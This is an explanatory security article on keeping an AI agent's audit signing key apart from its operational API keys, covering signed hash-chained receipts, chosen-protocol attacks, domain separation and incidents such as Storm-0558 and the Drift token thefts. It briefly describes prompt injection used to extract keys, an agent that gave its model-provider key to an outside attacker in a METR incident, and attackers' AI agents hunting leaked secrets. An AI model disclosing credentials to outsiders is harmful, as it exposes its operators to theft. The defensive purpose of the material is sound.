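# Separating audit signing keys from operational API keys in AI agent systems

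## Agents, their keys and their audit records

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It needs operational keys, such as API keys, access tokens or private keys, to act on other systems such as databases, payment services and email services. A company that wants to show afterwards what its agent did needs another key, the audit signing key. Signatures made with this key show that the audit records came from the authorized signer and that nobody has changed them since they were signed.

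Audit signing keys and operational API keys are both short strings of secret data, and a developer can store them in the same file. Key separation means using different keys for different purposes, so that the misuse or theft of one does not compromise the other.

### One tool call

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool here is a program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that sends an email or queries a calendar.

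Suppose an online shop runs an ordinary customer-service agent that reads orders from the shop's database, issues refunds through a payment company's API (the set of requests the company accepts from outside software), and emails customers. Across all its conversations, the agent makes five tool calls a second, or 432,000 a day.

A customer writes in about a kettle that arrived broken. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, divide an agent's work into six steps, and the refund goes through them like this:

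1. The agent program receives the customer's message.
2. It sends the model everything relevant: the message, the shop's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of any earlier calls.
3. The model returns a piece of structured text that names a tool, `issue_refund`, and its arguments, order 1182 and 4000 cents.
4. The agent program parses that text, builds a request to the payment service, attaches the payment key and sends it.
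5. The payment service checks the key, makes the refund and replies. The program adds the reply to the model's context and goes back to step 2, where the model may now ask for an email to the customer.
6. When the model has nothing more to request, the program sends its final answer.

The model never contacts the payment service. It produces text, which the ordinary program around it turns into a request. The key is used only at step 4, so the model doesn't need to see it. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model not see the key, because an attacker could otherwise use prompt injection (text planted in the model's input to steer its behavior) to get the model to disclose it. The key must still be stored somewhere the program can reach. Some deployments keep keys in a tool gateway, a component between the agent and its tools that checks tool calls and passes them on, but the simplest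 deployments have no gateway.

### What an API key proves

The payment key in step 4 is a bearer secret. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for sending access tokens over the web, defines a bearer token as one that any party holding it can use in the same way as any other holder. The sender does not have to prove anything else. A plain API key works on the same principle. The token travels in one line of the request, after the words "Authorization: Bearer". The service serves the request if the token is valid and covers the action. It returns error 401 if the token has expired, and error 403 if the token is valid but does not cover the action.

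The service can recognize the key, and can therefore stop accepting it, but it cannot recognize the sender. If a thief copies the shop's payment key, the payment company cannot tell from the key whether the thief or the agent requested a refund. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity for this reason, and add that such keys tend to be long-lived and are hard to replace. They want agents to use short-lived credentials tied to a cryptographic key instead.

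A bearer key must also be sent to every service that checks it, and any of those services could then use it. That is tolerable between a shop and its payment company, since the key only gives access to the shop's account there. A bearer key would be useless for audit records, because the people who check them are often the ones who should least be able to write them.

### Authentication codes and signatures

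An audit record needs a check value that depends on both a secret and the record's exact contents. The two main options are a message authentication code, which the checker verifies with the same secret key that created it, and a digital signature, which the checker can verify with only a public key.

With a message authentication code, or MAC, the writer and the checker share one secret key, *k*. The writer computes *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) for a record *m* and stores *t* beside the record. The checker computes MAC(*k*, *m*) again and compares the result with *t*. The same key generates and validates the code, according to NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision of the US standards agency's main guidance on the subject. Anyone able to check a record can therefore also compute a valid code for some other record *m′*. If the shop gives its auditor *k*, the auditor could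 write a refund into the log, and in a dispute neither side could show a court which of them did it.

NIST accepts that a MAC can establish who sent a message if exactly two parties know the key. Each party knows which messages it wrote, so any other valid message must have come from its counterpart. Only those two parties can use this reasoning to identify the sender.

A digital signature scheme uses two keys. The signer holds a private key *sk* and uses it to compute a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) on a message *m*. Anyone with the matching public key *pk* can check the signature by running Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), but can't work out *sk* from *pk*. The shop can therefore give its public key to the auditor, the payment company and a regulator, and all three can check the log without being able to forge it. The shop needs signatures to convince outsiders that the log is authentic, though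 a MAC would be enough if only the shop checked it.

This makes the audit signing key unlike the payment key in a practical way. The payment key must go out with every request. The audit signing key never has to leave the component that uses it, because only the signatures travel. (Some operational keys are private keys too and share this advantage, but the common API key does not.)

### An audit record, field by field

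Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, proposes a small format for such records, which the proposal calls receipts. Each record is one line of JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields. For the kettle refund it might hold the following:

| Field | Value for the refund | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `step_id` | `r-0002` | Identifier of this action, unique within the log |
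| `action_id` | `issue_refund` | The kind of action |
| `params` | order 1182, 4000 cents | Details of the action |
| `success` | `true` | Whether the action succeeded |
| `ts_ms` | `1796119200000` | Time in milliseconds since the start of 1970 (here 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026) |
| `actor` | agent `support`, user `shop` | Who acted, and for whom (optional) |
| `prev_hash` | 64 characters | Digest of the previous line; absent from the first record |
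| `public_key` | 64 characters | The signer's public key |
| `signature` | 128 characters | The signature over the first seven fields |

To sign the record, the signer writes out the first seven fields in a fixed order, with no spaces between them and the names inside `params` sorted. It signs those bytes with Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm, then attaches the public key and the signature. A verifier has to rebuild exactly the same bytes, and a single different character makes verification fail. Programs differ in how they print fractions, so Sahu advises using whole numbers in a stated unit, and the refund therefore appears as 4000 cents instead of 40.00.

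Sahu also advises against putting message bodies or credentials in `params`, since companies keep these records for years and send them to outsiders. The record of the email to the customer would therefore hold a digest of the text (a short fingerprint computed from it), and the shop would store the email elsewhere. In Microsoft's developer lesson *Securing AI Agents with Cryptographic Receipts*, a travel-booking agent's records likewise hold digests of the arguments and result of each flight search.

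Some of the fields are less trustworthy than they look. The time comes from the signer's own clock. The `actor` field is the signer's own assertion unless an outside identity system backs it. The `public_key` field proves nothing by itself, because a forger can generate a new key pair, put the new public key in every record and sign the whole log consistently. The verifier has to get the real public key through another channel and compare it with the one in the records. Sahu makes this the last step of verification and insists that it is required.

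In the format described in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), each record centers on the decision about a tool call: allow, deny, limit the rate, or hold for human approval. The link to the previous record is optional.

### Three records in a chain

The `prev_hash` field turns a pile of signed records into a hash chain, a sequence in which each record contains a cryptographic digest of the one before. A hash function takes an input of any length and gives a digest of fixed length, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. Sahu's format uses the function SHA-256, written H below, and applies it to the whole previous line, signature included. For the kettle, the log might contain three lines:

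```
L1   read_order     order 1182               (no prev_hash)
L2   issue_refund   order 1182, 4000 cents   prev_hash = H(L1)
L3   send_email     order 1182               prev_hash = H(L2)
```

Suppose an employee who can write to the log file but does not have the audit signing key changes 4000 to 400 in the second record. The verifier starts at the top, and line 1 passes. The signature check fails at line 2 because the signer signed the original bytes. The chain also breaks at line 3, where the stored `prev_hash` no longer matches the digest of the altered line 2.

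If the employee tries to repair the break by writing the new digest into line 3, the signature on line 3 fails too, because `prev_hash` is one of the signed fields. The employee would have to re-sign both records, which requires the private key. Sahu includes a similar worked test with real keys and two records. Changing the user's name from "alice" to "mallory" in the first record causes a signature failure at line 1 and a chain break at line 2.

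Signatures alone would have caught this edit, but the chain is needed to detect a deleted record. If somebody removes line 2, the two remaining signatures are still valid, but line 3 holds the digest of a line that is no longer there. The chain reveals reordered or inserted lines in the same way.

Deleting the last line of the log leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. To detect the deletion, a verifier needs an external checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's length and latest digest, stored where the log's owner cannot rewrite it. The chain also does not reveal actions that the signer never recorded. It provides tamper evidence, meaning a later change to a record can be detected but not prevented.

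None of these record formats is an adopted standard. Sahu's and Farley's are Internet-Drafts, documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most internet protocols. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, anyone can write one, and drafts have no formal status. Sahu's is dated 16 August 2026, expires on 17 February 2027, and cites seven other drafts that specify similar records. The IETF's tracker lists Farley's as an individual submission.

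In July 2026 the IETF declined to hold a session on the subject, which Kühlewind (2026) had requested in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. Work on the operational side is further along, since a working-group document has already replaced *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. Sahu reports that commercial Mac software already uses the receipt format, but the field names above are best taken as one example among several. The underlying signatures and hash chains are much older and don't depend on which draft becomes the standard.

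### Every key in one process

The quickest way for the shop to build all this is to run a single process (one running program) and give it every key through environment variables, which are named values the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The process would hold five keys: one for the model provider, a login for the order database, the payment key, the email key and the audit signing key. Supplying the first four this way is common practice according to TechStackups' *Authenticating AI Agents*, which says almost everyone hands an agent a whole file of such keys but gives no figures. The audit signing key would be added to the same file.

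Every record in the resulting log would carry a valid signature and a correct link to the previous record. An auditor with the public key could confirm this for all 432,000 of a day's records without asking the shop for anything else.

But the employee with the altered refund failed only because they didn't have the private key, and in this deployment any code running inside the agent process can read both that key and the payment key. Sahu says that anyone who steals the signing key, or runs code with the same access as the signer, can write a log that passes every check and describes things the agent never did. Sahu's format is meant for a different arrangement, in which the signer is a checkpoint separate from the agent.

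Suppose the shop moves only the audit signing key out of the agent process and into a separate signer, leaving the other four keys where they are. The agent still reads orders, pays refunds and sends email as before. What can an attacker who has taken over the agent process no longer do, and what can the auditor now safely believe about the log that they couldn't before?

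## One key for one purpose

Both answers depend on how separate the two keys are. Moving the audit signing key into its own signer achieves little if another key in the agent process can also produce records that pass verification, or if the signer also uses its key for a second purpose that an outsider can influence. The rule against this, called key separation, long predates AI agents.

### The rule and NIST's reasons

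Key separation holds between two purposes under three conditions. Each purpose has its own key. Knowing one key, or any number of results computed with it, does not help anyone compute the other key or its results. Whoever checks a result for one purpose accepts only the key for that purpose. A system with two keys still breaks the rule if someone can compute one key from the other or if a verifier accepts either key.

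*On the Joint Security of Encryption and Signature, Revisited* (Paterson, Schuldt and colleagues, 2011) presents the principle as a construction. A compound private key contains a signature key and an independently generated decryption key, and each operation uses only its own key. The shop's compound key would be (*sk*, *k*<sub>pay</sub>), where signing a record uses only *sk* and paying a refund uses only *k*<sub>pay</sub>.

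*Securely Combining Public-Key Cryptosystems* (Haber and Pinkas, 2001) gives a short argument for why independent keys are safe together. Suppose access to the payment system made it easier to forge audit records. The payment key has no connection with the signing key, so an attacker could generate their own payment key, run an imitation of the payment system with it, and get the same help. Access to the real payment system therefore doesn't improve the attacker's chances. The argument fails for related keys, because the attacker may not be able to build the imitation without knowing part of the secret.

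NIST's draft guidance of December 2025 has the rule in one line: in general, a single key should serve only one purpose, such as encryption, integrity authentication or digital signatures. NIST took comments until 5 February 2026 but has not issued a final version. Revision 5, from 2020, remains the current standard, as the consultancy Encryption Consulting notes in *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*

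NIST gives three reasons:

- Using the same key in two cryptographic processes may weaken one or both of them.
- Limiting what a key does limits the damage if somebody steals it.
- Some uses interfere with each other. NIST's example is a key pair for RSA, a common public-key algorithm, that both signs messages and decrypts other keys. The owner should destroy a signing key at the end of its working life, but may need the decryption key for longer to read old data. Nobody can both destroy a key and keep it.

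The rule does allow one process to provide several services, so a single signature can establish both a record's origin and its integrity.

NIST also sorts keys by purpose, and three of its types matter here.

| Type | What it is for | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Signature key | Showing where messages, documents and stored data came from and that they are unchanged, so that the signer can't plausibly deny them later | The audit signing key |
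| Authentication key | Proving identity at the start of a session, or authorization to perform some action | A key that answers a service's login challenge |
| Authorization key | Giving its holder privileges; in the symmetric version, both the party granting access and the party seeking it know the key | The payment key, roughly |

The payment key is only a rough match because the shop sends it whole instead of computing with it, which makes it closer to what NIST calls a password.

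NIST points to the same signature algorithm standards for the private keys of all three types. A key used to sign records is mathematically no different from one used to log in, so a developer could generate one Ed25519 pair and use it for both. One practical difference is how long the signatures must remain verifiable. NIST notes that once a private key is no longer used to sign login challenges, nobody needs its public key. But people may go on checking stored signatures long after the signer has destroyed the private key.

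### When the payment key also protects the log

Suppose a developer at the shop wants tamper evidence without managing another secret. The payment key is already in the program's environment, so for each record *m* the program stores the authentication code *t* = MAC(*k*<sub>pay</sub>, *m*).

With a good MAC, nobody can work out *k*<sub>pay</sub> from the codes, and the employee who changed 4000 cents to 400 still couldn't produce a matching code without the key. The problem is that others also have the key.

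The payment company receives *k*<sub>pay</sub> with every request. It can write a record *m′* in which the agent asks for a refund of 40,000 cents, compute MAC(*k*<sub>pay</sub>, *m′*), and produce a line as valid as any in the shop's log. If the company paid out ten times too much for the kettle, the shop's log is no use in the dispute, since each side can produce a valid record with its own figure.

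The auditor, by contrast, has too much power. Checking the codes requires *k*<sub>pay</sub>, which is a bearer key, so every auditor who can check the kettle refund can also issue refunds. If the shop lets an auditor, a regulator and an insurer check its log, three more organizations can spend its money, and a thief can steal the key from three more places. The shop can't solve this by making the key read-only, because then the agent couldn't pay refunds with it.

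Cancelling the key also causes problems. If *k*<sub>pay</sub> leaks, the shop should have the payment company cancel it within minutes. But the auditor still needs the cancelled key to check old records, and the thief can use it to compute valid codes for backdated records. This is an example of NIST's third reason, with a payment key and a log in place of decryption and signing.

If the log used a second, randomly generated MAC key, the payment company could no longer forge records and the auditor could no longer spend money. The auditor could still forge records, because anyone who can verify a MAC can also create one.

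### When the login key also signs records

Suppose the shop keeps its audit signing key in a separate signer, and one of its suppliers offers a more secure way to log in to its ordering service than a bearer key. The service sends a random challenge *c*, the shop returns a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *c*), and the service checks it with the shop's public key. The shop never sends the private key, and a recorded login can't be reused because the next challenge will be different. Since the shop already has a signer, the developer lets it answer the challenges with the audit key.

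The supplier chooses *c*, though. A hostile supplier can send the signed part of a false record in place of random bytes:

```
{"step_id":"r-0003","action_id":"place_order",
 "params":{"item":"kettle","quantity":500},
 "success":true,"ts_ms":1796119260000,"prev_hash":"..."}
```

(The line breaks are only for readability.) The signer signs these bytes as it would any challenge. The supplier adds the shop's public key and the signature, and now has a valid record of an order for 500 kettles that the agent never placed.

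The supplier needs the digest of the last genuine line to fit the record into the chain, and it can compute that digest if the shop shares its log. Otherwise, it can omit `prev_hash` and present the record as the start of a separate log. Neither method requires stealing anything or removing the key from the signer.

The signer could refuse any challenge that looks like a record. That works for Sahu's receipts, where the signature covers the readable text. It would not work for a log format that signs a 32-byte digest of each record, because a digest looks as random as a legitimate challenge.

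Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner named the chosen-protocol attack in *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack*, a 1997 workshop paper. In this attack, the attacker writes a new protocol that uses the same key material as the target protocol. The new protocol can be very strong by itself, and the harm comes from how the two interact.

Canetti, Meadows and Syverson report in *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols* (2002) that for any cryptographic protocol, one can construct another that interacts with it insecurely, provided the two share some secret. Such constructions aren't always realistic, but Kelsey and his coauthors found many that were. So the shop can't make its record format safe through good design alone if the same key is also used in protocols that other people design.

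In the *Protocols* chapter of *Security Engineering*, Anderson (2020) describes an adult website run by criminals that asks a visitor to prove their age by signing a value X with their phone. Meanwhile, the criminals order ten gold coins in the visitor's name, and X is the transaction data that the coin dealer wants the buyer to approve. When the visitor signs, the criminals get the gold. Anderson adds that a real weakness of this kind got into international standards in the 1990s, when the standards for digital signatures and authentication could be run back-to-back. An AI agent is in much the same position as the phone owner, since each new service it connects to may bring a login protocol that its operator had no part in designing.

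The confusion can also arise within a single protocol. Canetti and colleagues describe an attack on an early version of SSL, a protocol that encrypted web connections. A client could prove its identity by signing the session key and a challenge from the server, but the signed data did not show whether the client was opening a new session or reconnecting to an old one. An intruder who had broken the weak key of a current session could use it to open a new session with the server under strong encryption. The intruder then passed the server's challenge to the client as if it were part of a reconnection, and sent the client's signature back to the server. Later versions fixed this by having the parties sign a hash of all the earlier messages.

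### Purpose labels

The usual remedy is domain separation, which means putting a label for the purpose into the signed bytes. With ‖ for joining two strings, the shop's signer would compute:

```
for a record:   s = Sign(sk, "audit-record-v1:" ‖ m)
for a login:    s = Sign(sk, "login-v1:" ‖ c)
```

Whoever checks a signature first puts the expected label in front of the message. If the supplier again sends the false record *m′* as a challenge, the signer signs "login-v1:" ‖ *m′*, but the auditor's program checks the signature against "audit-record-v1:" ‖ *m′*. The two strings differ from the first character, so the check fails. Putting the audit label inside the challenge doesn't help the supplier, because the signer still puts the login label first.

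Canetti and colleagues recommend a similar method, in which the party answering a challenge signs a hash of the challenge together with text stating what it believes the challenge is for.

The signer has to add the label itself, because if the agent program sends bytes that are already labeled, whoever controls that program chooses the label. Records and logins also need separate entry points so that the signer can distinguish them. Every use of the key must carry a label, including uses that seem harmless.

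Varda (2015), in *Is that ASCII or is it Protobuf?*, shows what can go wrong when only one of the formats has a label. Varda starts with a login message that no person would mistake for anything else:

```
z.example.com login challenge:1Z5ns8ectRGTMNYz3NHdB 699a674d30fc3bd42ec3619cfab13deb
```

The same string is also a valid bank check for $100. The bank in the example stores checks in Protocol Buffers, a compact binary format from Google. In that format each field here opens with a single character whose numeric code equals 8 times the field number, plus 2 if text follows or 0 if a whole number follows. In Varda's check, field 8 is the account to pay, field 9 the amount and field 15 an optional memo. The bank's program reads the login message like this:

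| Characters | Numeric code | What the bank's program reads |
|---|---|---|
| `z` | 122 = 8 × 15 + 2 | Field 15, the memo, is next, and it is text |
| `.` | 46 | The memo is 46 characters long |
| `example.com` to `3N` | | The memo |
| `H` | 72 = 8 × 9 + 0 | Field 9, the amount, is next, and it is a number |
| `d` | 100 | 100 dollars |
| `B` | 66 = 8 × 8 + 2 | Field 8, the account, is next, and it is text |
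| space | 32 | The account number is 32 characters long |
| `699a…3deb` | | The account number |

The label meant to make the message safe ends up in the memo field. If the format had no memo field, the program would have skipped the text without giving an error.

Varda picked the field numbers to make this work, and a malicious designer could do the same without anyone noticing. Two formats could also collide by accident, though I expect that to be rare.

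Varda advises deciding exactly what format of data a signing key will sign when creating it, and accepting its signatures for nothing else. Labels also work if every application using the key includes one and the labels don't conflict, but Varda thinks a different key for each purpose is probably better. Sahu's receipts have no purpose label among their signed fields, so a shop that uses them should use the key only to sign receipts.

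### Schemes that can safely share a key

The rule is not always mathematically necessary. Haber and Pinkas examined whether keys need to be independent and found that in many cases an encryption scheme and a signature scheme can safely share key material.

In their model, the attacker tries to break one scheme while getting answers from the other. For example, an attacker trying to forge signatures may ask for the decryption of any message. The proof requires a simulator that answers those requests convincingly without the private key. If the attacker can't tell the simulator's answers from real ones, the real ones don't help break the scheme. Haber and Pinkas proved this for several well-known schemes, in some cases with identical private keys, but they did not find a general test for which combinations are safe.

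Paterson and colleagues define the goal, joint security, with two games. In the signature game, the attacker may request signatures on any messages and decryptions of any ciphertexts, and wins by producing a valid signature on a message it never submitted for signing. In the encryption game, the attacker gets the same two kinds of help and must tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains. A combined scheme is jointly secure if no feasible attacker has a meaningful chance of winning the signature game or does meaningfully better than random guessing in the encryption game.

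They also construct a pair of schemes that fails completely. Every signature has the decryption key attached to the end, and decrypting a malformed ciphertext returns the signing key. Each scheme is secure alone because the key it reveals isn't used for anything. When the two are used together, an attacker can get both keys from one signature and one malformed ciphertext.

That example is artificial, but the simplest version of RSA has a natural one. With private exponent *d* and public modulus *N*, the owner signs a message *m* by computing *m*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *N*, and decrypts a ciphertext *c* by computing *c*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *N*. These are the same calculation, so anyone who can get the owner to decrypt *m* gets a signature on it. Real systems add formatting to the message first, which blocks this direct attack but doesn't always make it safe to use one key for both purposes.

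EMV, the worldwide standard for chip payment cards, lets a card use one RSA key pair for both encryption and signing. *On the Joint Security of Encryption and Signature in EMV* (Degabriele, Lehmann and colleagues, 2011) showed that an attacker who can learn part of the result of decryptions can forge a signature on a message of their choice. An attacker with a device between the card and the terminal might use this to complete an offline purchase without the PIN. The attack is theoretical, but it works against the standard's actual algorithms.

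Card makers had a reason to take the risk, since a shared key pair saves storage, certificates and code on a very small chip. The shop would save only one 64-character public key. Haber and Pinkas themselves say independent keys should always be preferred.

The proofs and labels don't protect against a stolen key. In these proofs, the attacker receives signatures and decryptions but never the private key. A thief who has copied *sk* can compute Sign(*sk*, "audit-record-v1:" ‖ *m′*), using whatever label the auditor expects. Only NIST's second reason for separating keys applies to theft. If records need a different key, a thief who takes the login key can log in as the agent but cannot sign a record.

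Haber and Pinkas say they studied only cryptographic security, and note that two keys may also need different lifetimes, storage, revocation policies and access rights. Access rights matter most for an agent, because the agent process needs its operational keys to work but does not need to hold the audit signing key.

### Two keys from one master secret

A harder case is a system that generates one random secret and computes its other keys from it. The shop could keep a master secret *K* and derive two private keys:

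```
k_log   = PRF(K, "audit-record")
k_login = PRF(K, "login")
```

The outputs of a pseudorandom function (PRF) look like unrelated random strings to anyone who doesn't know *K*. An Ed25519 private key is 32 random bytes, so both outputs can serve as private keys.

Somebody who steals `k_login` can't compute `k_log` from it, but somebody who steals *K* can compute both. Canetti and colleagues call keys like `k_login` and `k_log` "cryptographically independent" and recommend deriving them when a protocol and an application would otherwise share a key. The Internet Key Exchange protocol, which sets up encrypted network connections, uses this technique.

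NIST classifies a key like *K* as a key-derivation key, or master key, whose one purpose is to produce other keys. Deriving keys from *K* therefore doesn't break the rule, but anyone who can read *K* effectively holds every key derived from it. If the agent process reads *K* at startup to derive its own login key, an attacker in that process can also derive the audit signing key, which makes the separate signer pointless. If another component holds *K* and gives the agent only `k_login`, a theft from the agent doesn't expose the audit signing key. Generating two random keys instead of deriving them avoids the problem.

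A related shortcut is to derive the log's MAC key from the payment key, as PRF(*k*<sub>pay</sub>, "audit-record"). An auditor with the derived key can check records but can't issue refunds, because the derived key doesn't reveal *k*<sub>pay</sub>. However, the payment company has *k*<sub>pay</sub>, so it can derive the MAC key itself and still forge the log.

### The verifier has to enforce the purpose

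Microsoft had separate keys, but an intruder got past the separation. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, an espionage group that investigators link to China, broke into email accounts at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments, and 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, describes how the intrusion happened.

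When a user logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a signed statement that the holder is that user. Microsoft ran separate identity systems for consumer and business accounts, each with its own signing keys. Storm-0558 had obtained a consumer signing key from 2016, which Microsoft had meant to retire in 2021, and used it to sign its own tokens. Those tokens should have given access only to consumer email.

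At customers' request, Microsoft set up a single address where their software could find the active signing keys of both systems. But it did not adequately update the software libraries that it and its partners used, so the libraries did not distinguish consumer keys from business keys. Certain applications, including mail, then accepted tokens signed with either system's key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, this flaw and the stolen key together gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but by March 2024 it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

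Microsoft had followed the rule when it issued keys, but its software did not enforce the separation when it checked them. Two keys that a verifier treats as interchangeable are arguably worse than one shared key, because a thief can go after whichever is easier to steal. Proper checks would have kept the group out of the business accounts, but they would not have prevented the theft, and the group could still have read consumer email.

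The stolen key signed login tokens, but an audit log can fail in the same way. Suppose the shop publishes two public keys on one web page, one for the agent's logins and one for audit records, and the auditor's program accepts a record if either key verifies it. The agent process holds the private login key, so an attacker who takes over that process can sign false records that the auditor's program will accept, even though the audit signing key is safe in its separate signer.

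The page therefore needs to list each key's purpose, and the auditor's program has to pick the key by purpose before it checks any signature. NIST includes a key's intended purpose in the metadata that the key's owner must protect. This protection matters because anyone who can edit the shop's page could relabel the login key.

Existing ways of marking a key's purpose are often too broad to limit it to one use. Varda notes that PGP, an email encryption system, offers only "encryption", "signing", "certification" and "authentication" for its subkeys, and that the purpose field in X.509 certificates, the kind websites use, is similarly limited. A key marked "signing" could sign an audit record, a contract or a software update. The shop has to define a narrower purpose, such as "audit records of the support agent", and the auditor's program should reject any record whose key is not on the list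 for that purpose, even if the signature is valid.

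## What theft of each key allows

The shop now keeps its audit signing key in a separate signer, and its auditor's program accepts only records signed with that key. The agent process still holds the four operational keys. An attacker might copy an operational key, the audit signing key, or both. An attacker might instead use hostile text to get the agent to do something harmful, without copying any key.

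A thief who has copied a key can use it from their own computer. An attacker who takes over the agent process can also send false requests to the signer, which accepts requests from that process and could sign them. The next section deals with that problem.

### The payment key alone

A thief with a copy of the payment key can request refunds just as the agent program does. If the key covers the whole account rather than only refunds, the thief might also be able to change the bank account that receives the shop's income.

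Refunds usually go back to the card that made the purchase, but a thief can still profit by buying a kettle with their own card, waiting for it to arrive, and then refunding the order with the stolen key. Thieves can also profit from the shop's other operational keys. The database login gives them customers' names and addresses, the email key lets them write to those customers as the shop, and the model provider's key lets them run AI models at the shop's expense.

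The thief's request goes straight to the payment company without passing through the agent or the signer, so the signed log has no record of it. The agent's genuine records stay unchanged, and the thief can't add a valid record, such as one that blames the agent, because they don't have *sk*.

A missing record is weaker evidence than a signed one, though, because a refund without a record could come from a thief or from a fault that let the agent pay without notifying the signer. To find such refunds, the shop has to compare its log with a list that somebody else keeps.

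### Comparing the log with the payment company's list

Bookkeepers call this comparison reconciliation. Suppose that for 1 December the payment company lists 412 refunds, while the signed log holds 405 records of successful ones. Call the company's list *P* and the log's list *L*. Each matched pair counts once on both sides, so the unmatched items must account for the difference:

```
(refunds in P with no record in L) − (records in L with no refund in P) = 412 − 405 = 7
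```

At least seven refunds therefore have no record, and there could be more. If two of the log's records matched no refund, nine refunds would lack a record and the totals would still differ by seven. The shop has to match refunds to records one by one instead of comparing totals.

Matching by order number and amount mostly works, but it can't distinguish two part-refunds of 2000 cents on the same order. Giving each refund a reference works better. Many payment companies accept a reference with a request, and the agent program could use the record's `step_id`, such as `r-0002` for the kettle. A thief who has seen the log could copy that reference, so the shop should let each record match only one refund. A second refund marked `r-0002` would then have no matching record.

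Suppose all 405 records match and seven refunds are left over. Most will probably have innocent explanations:

| Refunds | Explanation | Where the shop finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Employees made them by hand on the payment company's website | The company's list names the staff accounts |
| 1 | The company paid, but its reply never reached the agent | The log has a record with the same reference and `success` set to `false` |
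| 1 | The company dated the refund 23:59:59, and the signer dated it two seconds later | The record is in the next day's log |
| 2 | None | The company's list shows only that the requests used the payment key |

The last two refunds are the reason for the comparison. If the payment company also stores the network address behind each request, the shop can use it to narrow down the cause. An address outside the shop suggests a thief, while the agent's own address suggests that the signer missed something or that an attacker is inside the agent process.

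The shop can do the same with any service that keeps its own list of actions, such as the email company. This is harder with the order database if the shop runs it, because an intruder may be able to change the database's access log too.

### Records the thief cannot delete

Reconciliation fails if the stolen key also lets the thief edit the other list. In August 2025, thieves tried something like this with access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an application that companies connect to services such as Salesforce, where many keep customer records. Drift uses a token from each connected company to act on that company's Salesforce account.

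*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google report, says that an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from numerous companies' Salesforce instances from 8 August until at least 18 August. The intruder first counted the accounts, users and support cases, then exported the data and searched it for more secrets, including Amazon cloud access keys and passwords.

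The intruder also deleted the query jobs. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that investigated the same thefts, thinks this was probably meant to hide what the jobs had done. But Larsen and colleagues say the deletions did not affect the logs, and they told companies to review the Drift application's logins, the activity of the user account it connected through, and the events that record each executed query. They don't explain why the logs were unaffected, but it is probably because the tokens let their holder control query jobs but not Salesforce's own event logs.

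Before the shop relies on the payment company's list, it should check whether the payment key can delete or edit entries there. If the key can, the shop needs a different list that the key can't change.

Drift's customers also had difficulty telling the intruder's queries from the real application's, because both used the same tokens and appeared in Salesforce's logs as Drift. Google published network addresses and program names to help identify the hostile queries, but that works only if the intruder uses recognizable ones. A signed log of Drift's genuine queries would have allowed a more direct check, since any query that appeared only in Salesforce's log would have needed explaining.

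Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially stolen.

### How long a theft goes unnoticed

A comparison can reveal a theft only if someone makes it. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, described a theft that lasted three weeks. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a rented server through an application that AI had largely written. The application was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled it and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its model provider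 key, and received it.

The attacker then used model credits worth about $600,000. The key worked only for public models, the developer had given METR the credits for free, and METR believes the attacker saw no sensitive information. METR gives several reasons for not noticing sooner:

- Its evaluations normally use huge amounts of model output and produce many odd errors, so heavy use and error messages didn't look strange.
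- Its internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding its rate limit.
- METR wasn't paying for the credits, so no bill arrived, and the key had no spending limit.

METR found the theft when it realized that no evaluation accounted for the rise in usage. This was also reconciliation, between the provider's usage figures and what the staff knew about their own work. With a record of how much model output each run used, a program could have made the same comparison every day. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and started monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

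Thieves who use AI agents need much less than three weeks. ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, which normally means authorized attempts to break into a system. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), a user called Autumn-27 published the program on GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks. By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX, the agentic AI framework* (2026) had named six groups that had used it.

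Some of these attackers went looking for operational keys in public code. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes agents that searched GitHub for application secrets, which let a program log in as a particular application, and then used those secrets inside the victims' organizations. In one case, an agent found a secret, logged in with it, and began taking data from Azure Key Vault five minutes after its search started. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) adds that some of the agent's requests failed at first because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface. The agent corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later, without human help. (Help Net Security counts this case as part of the ARTEX campaign, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* points out that Microsoft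 attributed it to AI agents in general.)

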